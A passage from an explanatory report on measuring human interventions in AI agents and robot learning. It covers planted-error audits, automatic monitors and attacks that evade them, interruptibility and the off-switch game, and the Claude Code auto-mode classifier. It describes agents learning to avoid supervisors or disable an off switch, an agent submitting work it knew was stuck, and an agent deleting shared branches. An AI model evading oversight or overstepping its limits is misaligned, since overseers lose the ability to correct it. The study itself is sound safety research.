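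Supervisors who know about planted errors may pay closer attention, as participants seemed to do after a visible failure. Their measured detection rate would then not represent people who work without planted errors. But closer attention is good for safety, which is a good reason to keep planting errors.

#### Second reviewers

A second person can check the same work independently. If the first reviewer finds n₁ errors, the second finds n₂, and both find m of the same ones, the estimated total number of errors is n₁ × n₂ / m. If the reviewers find four and five errors with two in common, the estimate is 4 × 5 / 2 = 10. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

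The estimate assumes that an error the first reviewer found is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, both tend to find the obvious errors. Suppose the agent makes five easy errors, which each reviewer catches 90% of the time, and five hard ones, which each catches 10% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds five errors and both find the same 4.1, so the formula gives about six errors instead of 10. The result is best treated as a minimum. A second reviewer takes as much time as the first, so most employers could afford one only for a random sample of tasks.

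An automatic monitor is cheaper than a human supervisor and may miss different things. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where the contents of each file came from. It flagged 107 of 120 unsafe actions and 5 of 120 safe ones. It detected 86% of the harder cases, which depend on earlier steps, but this fell to 75% against attacks designed to get past it. The monitor needs a complete record of what the agent did, which many real systems don't keep.

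#### Replaying the event without the intervention

Unnecessary interventions need a different method, one that estimates what the agent would have done if nobody had stepped in. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers more than 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix, almost all with a driver on board. When the driver took over, Waymo's engineers simulated whether the car would otherwise have hit something, including how other road users would probably have reacted. The paper reports 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects, and 29 more that would have happened if the driver hadn't taken over.

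Waymo's cars had about one actual contact per 340,000 miles. Adding the contacts that simulation predicted would have happened without the driver's takeover raises the rate to one per 130,000 miles, which is a better guide to how the same car would do without a driver. The simulation depends on assumptions about how people react, and Waymo was judging its own cars. A takeover that prevents no collision may still have been necessary, for example to stop the car from running a red light.

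Replays are easier for many software agents. A developer can save a copy of the files at each intervention and let the agent continue in the copy without the correction. The agent may act differently each time, so the developer needs to run it several times. If the developer had stopped the agent from deleting a test, and it deletes the test in seven out of ten runs, the intervention was probably justified. Replays don't work when the next step depends on a real person, such as a customer who answers an email.

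A replay starts from an intervention, so it can't reveal errors that the supervisor missed. Replays give the number of unnecessary interventions in the formula, and planted errors or second reviewers give the detection rate.

#### Adjusting for the driver

Paz and colleagues say that their measures account for "safety driver dependability", meaning the distance and time for which the driver held control after each intervention. This shows how much the car depended on her, not how good a driver she was, and it doesn't adjust for errors she missed. The same driver made every intervention in their study, so differences between drivers don't distort comparisons between routes, but the study doesn't show what the results would have been with another driver.

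Comparing two agents is fairer when each supervisor works with both. Suppose a new agent makes 5 errors where the old one made 10. Supervisor A would record about 14 interventions with the old agent and 9.5 with the new one, a ratio of 1.5, and supervisor B would record 5 and 3, a ratio of 1.7. Both ratios understate the twofold improvement because the number of unnecessary interventions stays the same. Using replays to exclude those interventions leaves A with 9 and 4.5 and B with 4 and 2, which gives the correct ratio for both. This works only if each supervisor is equally watchful with both agents, and research on complacency suggests that people will watch the better one less closely.

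## Interventions as score and training data in robot learning

When a supervisor takes over from a robot, she shows it what to do in a situation it was handling badly. Researchers who train robot arms and experimental cars record these takeovers and use them as training data. Many also count them and treat a falling count as a sign that the training works. The supervisor's decisions therefore affect both the training data and the score, which makes the score harder to trust.

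### The training loop

Training usually starts with imitation. A person steers the robot through a task a few dozen times, and a neural network learns to reproduce the movements from the robot's camera and sensor recordings. The trained network is a policy, a rule for choosing the next movement. This technique, called behavioural cloning, breaks down when the policy makes a small mistake, because the robot is then in a position that no demonstration covered and makes a larger one. Luo, Dong and colleagues explain in *RLIF* (2023) that the accumulated error can grow with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the error. The error grows only in proportion to the length if the training data also includes an expert's actions in the situations that the policy itself gets into.

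Interventions are a natural source of such data. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, built a complete loop around them, called Sirius, at the University of Texas at Austin. In one of its tasks, a robot arm opens a drawer, puts a coffee pod in a holder and closes the drawer. The loop works like this:

1. An operator demonstrates the task, and the system trains a first policy on her demonstrations.
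2. The robot does the task under that policy while she watches.
3. When the robot goes wrong or is about to, she takes over with a 3D mouse, steers it out of trouble and hands back control.
4. The system records every step and labels it by who was in control.
5. It trains a new policy on all the data so far, giving extra weight to the steps in which she intervened.
6. The robot goes back to work under the new policy, and the loop repeats.

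Liu and colleagues ran three rounds on each of four tasks, two in simulation and two on a real arm. After each round, they plotted the share of recorded steps in which the operator was in control. This share fell over the rounds, and fell further than with an earlier method.

### Who decides when to take over

Most of these methods extend DAgger, an algorithm from 2011. While collecting data, DAgger chooses at random at each step, with weighted odds, whether the robot follows the person or the policy. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue that people steer badly under this arrangement because the car responds to only some of their inputs. In their version, the driver watches until she judges the car unsafe, then takes full control, brings it back to safety and returns control to the policy. Only the steps she drove during these recoveries become new training data.

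Kelly and colleagues taught a car to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. They trained the first policy on 10,000 steps of human driving, then ran five more rounds of up to 2,000 steps each. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, while behavioural cloning had one collision and left the road six times. The published rates imply test drives of only about a kilometre. By the rule of three, a kilometre without a road departure is compatible with a true rate of up to three per kilometre, so the difference between HG-DAgger and DAgger could easily be due to chance. Kelly and colleagues treat the road results as a reason for more testing.

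The last round yielded fewer than 2,000 steps because the car rarely needed help by then. This is a general problem with learning from interventions, since each run yields less training data as the robot improves. If takeovers last 20 steps and happen once every two runs, collecting 2,000 steps takes 200 runs. If they happen once every 20 runs, it takes 2,000 runs.

#### Robots that ask

HG-DAgger requires a person to watch the robot all the time. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) has the robot ask for help instead. It trains several copies of the policy on different samples of the data and measures how much they disagree about the next movement. This disagreement is used as a measure of novelty, or how unfamiliar the situation is. Another network estimates the chance that the robot will finish the task from its current state, and the risk is one minus that estimate. The robot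 asks for help when either the novelty or the risk is above a threshold.

The supervisor sets a budget for requests, such as 1% of steps, and the software places each threshold so that 1% of the situations the robot has met so far are above it. In a simulated task, novelty triggered requests in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%, so the two together used almost twice the budget. Because the thresholds move with the robot's experience, a much better robot would still ask for help in roughly the same share of situations. Its intervention rate during training therefore mostly reflects the chosen budget and is a poor measure of how good the robot is.

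The simulated task was to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger are two earlier methods in which the robot asks for human help. The training columns show averages over successful attempts.

| Method | Who decides | Interventions per training attempt | Human steps per training attempt | Success without help | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
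| LazyDAgger | Robot | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | Person | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

ThriftyDAgger made the fewest requests but needed more than twice as many human steps as HG-DAgger. To weigh one against the other, Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the supervisor as:

- burden = C × (L + I)

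Here C is the number of switches to human control, I is the number of steps the human takes each time, and L is the time she loses in switching, measured in steps. Applying the formula to the table gives 0.88L + 43.6 for ThriftyDAgger and 1.49L + 20.3 for HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger is therefore less of a burden only if L is more than about 38 steps, and the task lasts at most 175. But the formula leaves out the time spent watching, which is the main burden of HG-DAgger.

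Another result from the same experiment shows that a low count can be misleading. When Hoque and colleagues removed the novelty check, the trained robot asked for help 0.33 times per successful attempt, compared with 1.35 for the full version. But it failed to ask when it needed to, and with help available it completed only 12 of 20 attempts, while the full version completed all 20.

#### Many robots, few people

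Companies that run fleets of robots have to decide which robot gets help first. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, propose judging such decisions by the return on human effort. For M supervisors and N robots, it is:

- return on human effort = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

In their experiments, Hoque and colleagues give one point of reward per completed task and measure human time in hundreds of steps. Suppose two people supervise four robots. If the fleet completes 60 tasks with 200 steps of help, its return is ½ × 60 / (1 + 2) = 10. If it completes 90 tasks with 500 steps of help, its return is only 7.5. A fleet that completes 25 tasks with no help scores 12.5, the highest of the three. The measure improves on an intervention rate because it includes the work done, but it doesn't account for robot time. Hoque and colleagues also report completed tasks,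 idle time and the number of times a person had to reset a failed robot, which would show how poorly the third fleet performed.

Fleet-DAgger tested rules for assigning 10 supervisors to 100 simulated robots that were learning to walk or to turn a cube in one hand. The best rule sends supervisors first to robots that have failed and can't continue, then to uncertain ones, then to those at risk of failing. At the start it leaves failed robots idle, so that the supervisors spend their time teaching instead of picking robots up. Its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. On four real arms pushing a block, with two people helping over the internet, the advantage was small. The paper attributes this partly to people choosing arbitrarily between equally good pushes, which makes the policy look uncertain when it needs no help.

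### What the robot learns from a takeover

#### Weighting the steps around it

HG-DAgger learns only from what the person did. Sirius also uses the moment at which she did it. Liu and colleagues reason that the robot was probably doing badly just before the operator stepped in, so the system should not imitate those steps. They sort the data into four classes and give every step in class c the weight:

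- w(c) = P*(c) / P(c)

P(c) is the class's actual share of the data, and P*(c) is its target share in training. Interventions get half of the training share, and the 15 steps before each intervention get none. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and the robot's other steps get the rest. The table applies these rules to an invented data set.

| Class of step | Share of the data | Share in training | Weight |
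|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Interventions | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| The 15 steps before each intervention | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot steps | 60% | 30% | 0.5 |

The policy performed best when interventions made up half of the training mix. With fewer, it learned too little from the corrections, and with more, the data became too uniform. Liu and colleagues also tried keeping only 500 runs, discarding those with the fewest interventions. A policy trained on these runs performed as well as one trained on the full data, which was more than six times as large on one task. An hour in which the robot needs a lot of help is therefore more useful for training than an hour in which it needs none.

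#### Treating it as a penalty

Even a good supervisor may correct a robot badly. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that imitates her will learn to brake hard at the last moment instead of learning not to get that close. RLIF therefore uses reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to maximize its reward. The reward is −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step. The method needs no definition of the task, because the policy learns to avoid being interrupted.

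This works only if the timing of the interventions is informative. In simulation, Luo and colleagues modelled a supervisor who notices when the robot's action is worse than her own:

- P(intervention) = β if her action is better than the robot's by more than δ
- P(intervention) = 1 − β otherwise

δ is how much worse than the human supervisor's own action the robot's action has to be to count as bad. With β at 0.95, she misses 5% of bad actions and interrupts 5% of acceptable ones, so she would intervene on 5% of steps even if the policy were perfect.

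In a test with a simulated two-legged walker, the supervisor's own walking scored about 20 on a scale where an expert scores 100. RLIF reached 103, while HG-DAgger reached 12 because it could only copy the supervisor. When the supervisor intervened at random moments, RLIF reached 19. On a real arm with a human supervisor, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a tight hole with 100% success in about 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth with 95% success.

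#### Combining corrections with a separate reward

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) use corrections as examples but reward the robot only when a trained image classifier recognises that the task is complete. Their system, HIL-SERL, keeps one store of demonstrations and another of the robot's own experience. Corrections go into both, and every training batch takes half its data from each. As in Sirius, corrections therefore influence training much more than their share of the steps, but the robot can still discover better behaviour than the person showed it.

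Most tasks took between one and two and a half hours of training on the real robot. Luo and colleagues compared the results with imitation learning from the same amount of human data.

| Task | Training time | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Fit the top panel of a shelf | 1 hour | 35% | 100% |
| Fit a part to a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
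| Thread a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |

The robot was also 1.8 times as fast on average. The Jenga result did not involve corrections, because nobody can correct a whip in flight. The team used 30 demonstrations instead. On the full shelf, the robot succeeded in all 10 trials, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%.

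### Work since late 2025

Robot researchers now mostly start from vision-language-action models, which learn from images, text and robot movements and can follow instructions in words. In *π*0.6* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence improved such a model with demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by people who took over remotely. Its method, RECAP, estimates how much each action helped or hurt the robot's progress and gives the model that estimate during training, so it can learn from poor attempts as well as good ones. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. These results measure the work itself, so they are better evidence than a drop in takeovers would be.

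*BEE* (2026) leaves the large model unchanged and trains a smaller policy to adjust the movements it proposes. The smaller policy stays close to people's corrections where they are consistent and has more freedom where they vary. For example, if an operator plugging in a cable always approached at the same height but from varying sides, the policy would stay close to her height but could choose its own side. Over three real tasks and one simulated one, *BEE* succeeded 91.2% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two rival methods given the same amount of new data. It also had the lowest intervention rate on all three real tasks. Because *BEE* succeeded more often, a lenient operator is unlikely to explain its lower intervention rate.

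Other recent methods use the timing of each takeover to learn more from it. *OopsieRecover* (2026) has a vision-language model propose explanations for why the person stepped in, so that the robot can apply the lesson to other objects and scenes. Its average task progress was 61.0%, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the operator sees a preview of the robot's planned motion in the real workspace and can take over before a mistake happens. The system then learns to prefer the operator's motion to the unexecuted plan. These early interventions are good for training but harder to score, because nobody saw whether the plan would have failed.

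Researchers are increasingly concerned about the quality of the corrections. *ROVE* (2026) assumes that human interventions vary in quality because humanoid robots are hard to steer remotely. It cites earlier work in which a mismatch between the robot's pose and the operator's at takeover made the hand jump and left the robot performing worse afterwards. Such a takeover could cause another, which would inflate the count. *FlowCorrect* (2026) argues that full takeovers add to the operator's workload and uses brief nudges instead. *RoboPrompt* (2026) lets a person steer with occasional prompts and filters the steered runs before training on them. It reports better progress with less intervention. Because nudges and prompts are not takeovers, these two systems' intervention rates can't be compared directly with those of the other systems.

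### How the two roles conflict

#### Errors that the operator misses

An operator who tires or comes to trust the robot steps in less often, as earlier research on complacency suggests. In ordinary use this only distorts the measurement, but when the robot trains on the interventions, having fewer of them also changes what it learns. The effect depends on how the training method treats uncorrected errors.

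| Method | What happens to an uncorrected error |
|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | The system doesn't record it, so the policy learns nothing from it |
| ThriftyDAgger | The policy learns nothing from it, but the estimate of risk can |
| Sirius | The policy learns to imitate it, as an ordinary robot step |
| RLIF | The policy gets the best possible reward for it |
| HIL-SERL | The policy gets no reward if the task fails as a result |

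Sirius is vulnerable to slow reactions as well as missed errors. Liu and colleagues discard the 15 steps before each takeover because their operator took about two seconds to react. If she took four seconds by the end of a shift, another 15 steps of bad behaviour before each takeover would stay in the training data as acceptable. If she also missed some errors, the published intervention share would fall while the data got worse.

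The problem is most serious for RLIF, where the training objective and the score are the same. Suppose a robot packs boxes while a person watches through a camera that shows only the front. She interrupts when the robot dents the front of a box, so it learns to stop doing that, but it gets no penalty for denting the back. It could end up with no interventions while still damaging many boxes, and more training would not help. HIL-SERL avoids this problem because its reward comes from a classifier and doesn't depend on the operator, though the classifier also misses some failures.

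#### Learning the operator's threshold

Robots also learn how much risk their supervisors tolerate, and HG-DAgger does this explicitly. Each time the driver takes over, the system records how much its copies of the policy disagree, which Kelly and colleagues call doubt. It then averages the last quarter of these values and treats any situation with less doubt than that average as safe. If the average is 0.2 for a cautious driver and 0.4 for a bold one, the bold driver's car will treat more situations as safe.

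In the simulator, the threshold from one driver's takeovers separated dangerous situations from safe ones well because the driver's judgement was good. Cars that started in situations above the threshold crashed 12 times as often per metre as cars that started below it. But raising the threshold by a fairly small factor made the system class dangerous parts of the road as safe.

In RLIF, the supervisor's tolerance is δ. Luo and colleagues prove that the learned policy falls short of the best possible one by at most:

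- min(shortfall of her judgement, shortfall of her skill) + δε / (1 − γ)

ε is how often the learned policy departs from what she would do, and γ, a number just below 1, sets how much later rewards count. If she tolerates errors twice as large, the second term doubles. Her tolerance also lowers the number of interventions, so a more lenient supervisor gives the robot a better score and a weaker guarantee. The bound is a worst case and rests on the simplified model of when she steps in, but it shows why the two effects go together.

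#### Interventions that fall by design

In HIL-SERL, operators intervene often at first, then deliberately intervene less as the robot improves. Luo and colleagues also advise short, specific corrections and warn against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success, because the system then overestimates how well the task is going. This is sensible advice for training, but an intervention rate recorded under these instructions would fall partly because the operators were following them.

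Researchers disagree about what a takeover means. RLIF treats it as a sign that the preceding step was bad, so the robot learns to avoid interventions. *Q-OIL* (2026) studied real people supervising robot arms and found that they step in when progress stalls. Their decision therefore reflects the robot's ability over a stretch of time rather than one bad move, and the step just before the takeover may have been good. *Q-OIL* rewards the actions taken during an intervention, as a hint about where the robot should explore, and stops this bonus from spreading to other situations.

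### Keeping the score separate from the training

#### Trials without help

The simplest solution is to test each new policy without human intervention, as Liu and colleagues did after every round of Sirius. With help, the robot always completed the task, so only the unassisted trials could show whether the policy itself had improved. On the real arm, they used short trials to pick the best of five saved versions of the policy, then tested it in 32 new trials. That many trials gives only a rough estimate, since 28 successes would mean a 95% interval of about 71% to 96%. In simulation, they reported the average of the three best versions of each policy, which slightly inflates every method's score. The relative improvements over rival methods, 8% in simulation and 27% on the real arm, are more informative than the absolute figures.

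*ReF-HIL* (2026) applies the same principle to five tasks on a real robot arm. It measures unassisted success and human intervention separately, and tests its final policies without human help to find out which parts of the method matter.

Trials without help can be dangerous. Kelly and colleagues solved this by simulating the obstacles for a real car, so collisions hurt nobody. A safety driver monitored the car throughout, while another person taught it using a separate steering wheel. Other studies could adopt this arrangement, since it keeps the safety driver's interventions out of the training data.

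#### Fixed protocols

Comparisons are fairer when every method gets the same amount of human help. In Sirius, each round lasts until the operator's interventions add up to a third of the original demonstrations, so each policy learns from the same amount of correction. If the demonstrations came to 9,000 steps, a round would end after 3,000 steps of intervention, which would take 10,000 steps in total at a 30% intervention rate and 30,000 at 10%. A falling intervention share then means that the same amount of human control was spread over more steps, though an operator who steps in late would produce the same pattern.

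*BEE* compares methods using equal amounts of new data, and Kelly and colleagues tested every simulated policy on the same eight arrangements of obstacles. Such protocols can also specify when an operator should step in, for example when the gripper touches the wrong part. Operators can still get tired, but reviewers can check the recordings against a written rule afterwards.

#### New operators

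Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a single operator supervised each task, so the results may reflect that person's skill and tolerance for risk. Having somebody else do the scoring would help. The ThriftyDAgger paper comes closest to this. In its user study, 10 people each supervised three simulated robots under all four methods. Under the three methods in which the robots ask for help, participants also played a memory card game between requests.

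| Method | Interventions | Tasks completed | Pairs of cards found |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | No game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

HG-DAgger and LazyDAgger needed about the same number of interventions and completed the same number of tasks, but only LazyDAgger left people free to do something else. Counting interventions alone would miss that difference. The study compares ways of asking for help and doesn't test whether a robot trained by one person looks equally good when someone else supervises it. Testing that would require new operators to supervise the old and new policies in random order, without knowing which was which.

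Software supervisors don't get tired. The Fleet-DAgger paper used 10 trained programs to supervise 100 simulated robots. The programs behaved identically and switched between robots instantly, which makes methods easier to compare but can favour one that works badly with people. *Q-OIL* found that the usual simulated supervisors don't behave like real ones. When it replaced them with a model that steps in when progress stalls, the ranking of training methods came closer to the one from tests with real people.

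## Agents and products built to need fewer interventions

Developers can lower an intervention count in at least five ways, only one of which makes the agent more reliable. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks under one supervisor and makes 10 errors. She corrects eight of them, misses two, answers 20 questions from the agent and responds to 72 approval requests, for a total of 100 interventions. The table shows how five separate changes would affect the count.

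| Change | Corrections | Questions | Approvals | Total | Errors left in the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 20 | 72 | 100 | 2 |
| The agent makes half as many errors | 4 | 20 | 72 | 96 | 1 |
| The agent guesses instead of asking, and a quarter of its guesses are wrong | 12 | 0 | 72 | 84 | 3 |
| The tasks get easier, with half as many errors and questions | 4 | 10 | 72 | 86 | 1 |
| Software handles the approvals as well as she did | 8 | 20 | 0 | 28 | 2 |
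| The errors become harder to notice, and she catches 40% instead of 80% | 4 | 20 | 72 | 96 | 6 |

Halving the agent's errors and halving the share she notices both give a count of 96, but the finished work contains one error in the first case and six in the second. Handing the approvals to software lowers the count by far the most without changing the agent, though it may still be worth doing because it saves her the time of 72 approvals. Giving the agent easier tasks can also be sensible if people do the hard ones better. Whether the agent should guess instead of asking depends on how disruptive a question is compared with an error.

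### The price of a question

Suppose an agent loses 100 points for an error and pays c points to ask a question, and the answer always prevents the error. If its chance of error is p, guessing costs it 100p points on average. It will therefore ask when:

- p > c/100

Suppose the agent gets 50 tasks, each with a 10% chance of error. If c is 2, its threshold is 2%, so it asks about all 50 tasks and makes no errors. If c is 20, its threshold is 20%, so it never asks and makes about five errors. Raising c cuts the number of questions from 50 to zero without making the agent any better at the work.

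Whether the higher value of c is a mistake depends on how much of the supervisor's time a question takes. If each question takes time worth 2 points, the 50 questions take 100 points' worth and prevent errors worth 500. If each takes time worth 20 points, because she needs a long time to get back to her own work, the questions would take 1,000 points' worth and the agent is right not to ask. A developer who sets c high to make an agent look independent is accepting errors on the user's behalf.

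The rule also depends on the agent accurately estimating its chance of error. An agent that estimates a 1% chance when the true chance is 10% won't ask even when the penalty for asking is 2.

*PACT* (2026), a system for robots that help people with a series of tasks, has a reward of this kind. At each decision point the robot either asks or acts, and it earns:

- 1 if it acts without asking and didn't need to ask
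- 1 − c if it asks and needed to
- −c if it asks and didn't need to
- −1 if it acts without asking and should have asked

If p is the chance that the robot needs to ask, acting earns 1 − 2p on average and asking earns p − c. Asking is better when p > (1 + c)/3. Even with no penalty for asking (c = 0), the robot asks only when the chance that it needs to is above one in three, because a needless question forfeits the point for acting correctly alone. At c = 0.2 the threshold is 40%. A robot trained this way would ask no questions on any of the 50 tasks above, whatever the penalty. *PACT* also enforces a daily budget of questions, so the number of questions the robot asks depends partly on that limit.

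### Agents that learn while people interrupt them

An agent that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid interruptions instead of improving. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) looked for learning methods that would teach an agent neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them.

For example, imagine a warehouse robot that can deliver boxes through a corridor, which earns 10 points, or round the outside of the building, which earns 8. A supervisor in the corridor turns it back half the time, which earns nothing. Two standard learning methods value the corridor differently:

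- Sarsa averages over what the robot actually does next: ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5
- Q-learning uses the best action available next: max(10, 0) = 10

The Sarsa robot learns to go around the outside, so the supervisor's intervention count drops to zero, but only because the robot has learned to avoid her. The Q-learning robot keeps using the corridor, where she can still stop it.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it still learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa can easily be modified to have it. They also show that even idealised agents that no computer could run can be made safely interruptible in deterministic environments.

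The proof for Q-learning requires that the agent explore enough and that people not interrupt it all the time. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates these conditions in extending the idea to groups of learners. A robot that the supervisor always turned back would never learn that the corridor is worth 10.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tests this problem with an agent that can step on a button to disable its own off switch. Agents trained with Q-learning are indifferent to interruption, so they have no reason to use the button. This isn't guaranteed for Sarsa or for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly towards whatever earned more reward, although a simple modification sometimes provides the guarantee. Developers usually train language-model agents with policy-gradient methods, so the Q-learning result doesn't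 cover those agents.

In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) describes the property as part of the larger problem of building advanced agents that their creators can correct. The robot-learning method RLIF does the opposite of what Orseau and Armstrong recommend, because it penalises the robot for each intervention so that it learns to avoid them. This is harmless as long as the robot can avoid interventions only by doing the job better.

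#### The off-switch game

Orseau and Armstrong's agent is indifferent to being stopped. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when an agent has an incentive to let a person stop it. In their model, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human but is uncertain about U. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to allow or stop it. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the human.

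Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the human always decides correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot gains 4 by waiting. In general, the gain is:

- E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain can't be negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, and zero if the robot is certain.

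People make mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this can remove the incentive. If the human in the example chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, so the robot does better by acting alone once she is wrong more than a third of the time. Their own example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch. In their formal version, the human errs mostly when little is at stake, and the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is then:

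- σ² × (how steeply her chance of allowing the action rises with U) − |μ| × (her chance of overruling the robot's best guess)

A robot should wait for its supervisor when it is unsure about an action and the supervisor's response depends on how good that action is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct, while an underconfident one will be ineffective because it keeps deferring when it could have acted.

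The game has no penalty for waiting. If waiting took up human time worth 5 points in the example, the robot would act alone, because it gains only 4 by asking. This is the same asking threshold as before. The robot also makes only one decision, and the human's choice is its only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources, a robot might disable the switch, get the information, and then decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises their assumptions about beliefs and human error as typically unrealistic. It works out the robot's choice for any belief and any pattern of human mistakes, and finds that this choice depends on only five statistics.

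#### Software that learns to intervene

A third approach keeps the interventions but automates them. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person spend four hours watching an agent learn to play Atari games and blocking any move that would cause a catastrophe. They then trained a second program to imitate the person's decisions and take over the blocking. When the catastrophes were simple to recognise, the program prevented all of them without affecting how well the agent learned.

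The human intervention count fell to zero after four hours because the blocker had taken over the interventions. Saunders and colleagues estimate that their version wouldn't scale to harder environments, where a person would first have to label far too many situations. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes later work that trained classifiers to detect unsafe states and hand control to a safe policy. In robotics, *UniIntervene++* (2026) lets a learned agent decide when to intervene and keeps a person as a backstop.

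### Training language models when to ask

Agents that need help often don't ask for it. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 coding and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races without defining "quick". Agents could question a simulated person, who answered only if the question was about one of the gaps. The table shows the results for database tasks, with up to three attempts at each.

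| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Share of gaps it asked about | Share of its questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

The average task has 3.8 gaps. If each relevant question settled one gap, GPT-5.3-Codex asked roughly one question per task and Claude Opus 4.6 roughly four. GPT-5.3-Codex, which solved the fewest tasks, would therefore have had the lowest intervention rate. On coding tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask questions. All four models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

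Agents can't ask everything at the start. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the task description, it found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it also had access to the database. Agents also need to act on the problems they notice. In 45% of the failures where Claude had strayed from what the task required, it recognized in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

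Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller open model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. The model also received a final reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, finding one more adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, so asking a question raises the expected reward if the question has more than about a 15% chance of being relevant. This reward encourages far more questions than the one in *PACT*.

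After training, the model found more of the gaps, a larger share of its questions were relevant, and it solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks, and vice versa. The test used only 30 new tasks of each kind, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

Other researchers reward questions according to the value of the answer. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) rewards questions that bring out information the assistant didn't already have. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) measures how much more likely a separate, fixed model is to find the right answer after seeing the user's reply, so a question earns almost no reward if the reply doesn't change that likelihood. In *SpeakRL* (2025), another language model grades the questions, and the trained model's success rate was 80% higher than the untrained model's.

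*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) fixes the number of questions in advance and trains an 8-billion-parameter model to ask better ones, using both patient and impatient simulated users. The question count therefore stays the same however much the agent improves.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* presents the feature as a remedy for approval fatigue. Some users had turned off approval requests, which was risky because the agent sometimes went too far. According to the company's incident log, it had deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction and had tried to restructure a live database.

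Auto mode sorts the agent's actions into three groups:

- Reading and searching always go ahead.
- Edits to files inside the project go ahead, because the user can review and undo them.
- Everything else, including most commands, goes to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action.

The classifier first makes a quick decision, with instructions to block when in doubt, then looks more carefully at whatever it flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to allow an action. When it blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer approach. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

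Anthropic published these error rates for the original version:

| Test | Quick check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions by staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions allowed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks allowed (1,000 invented cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

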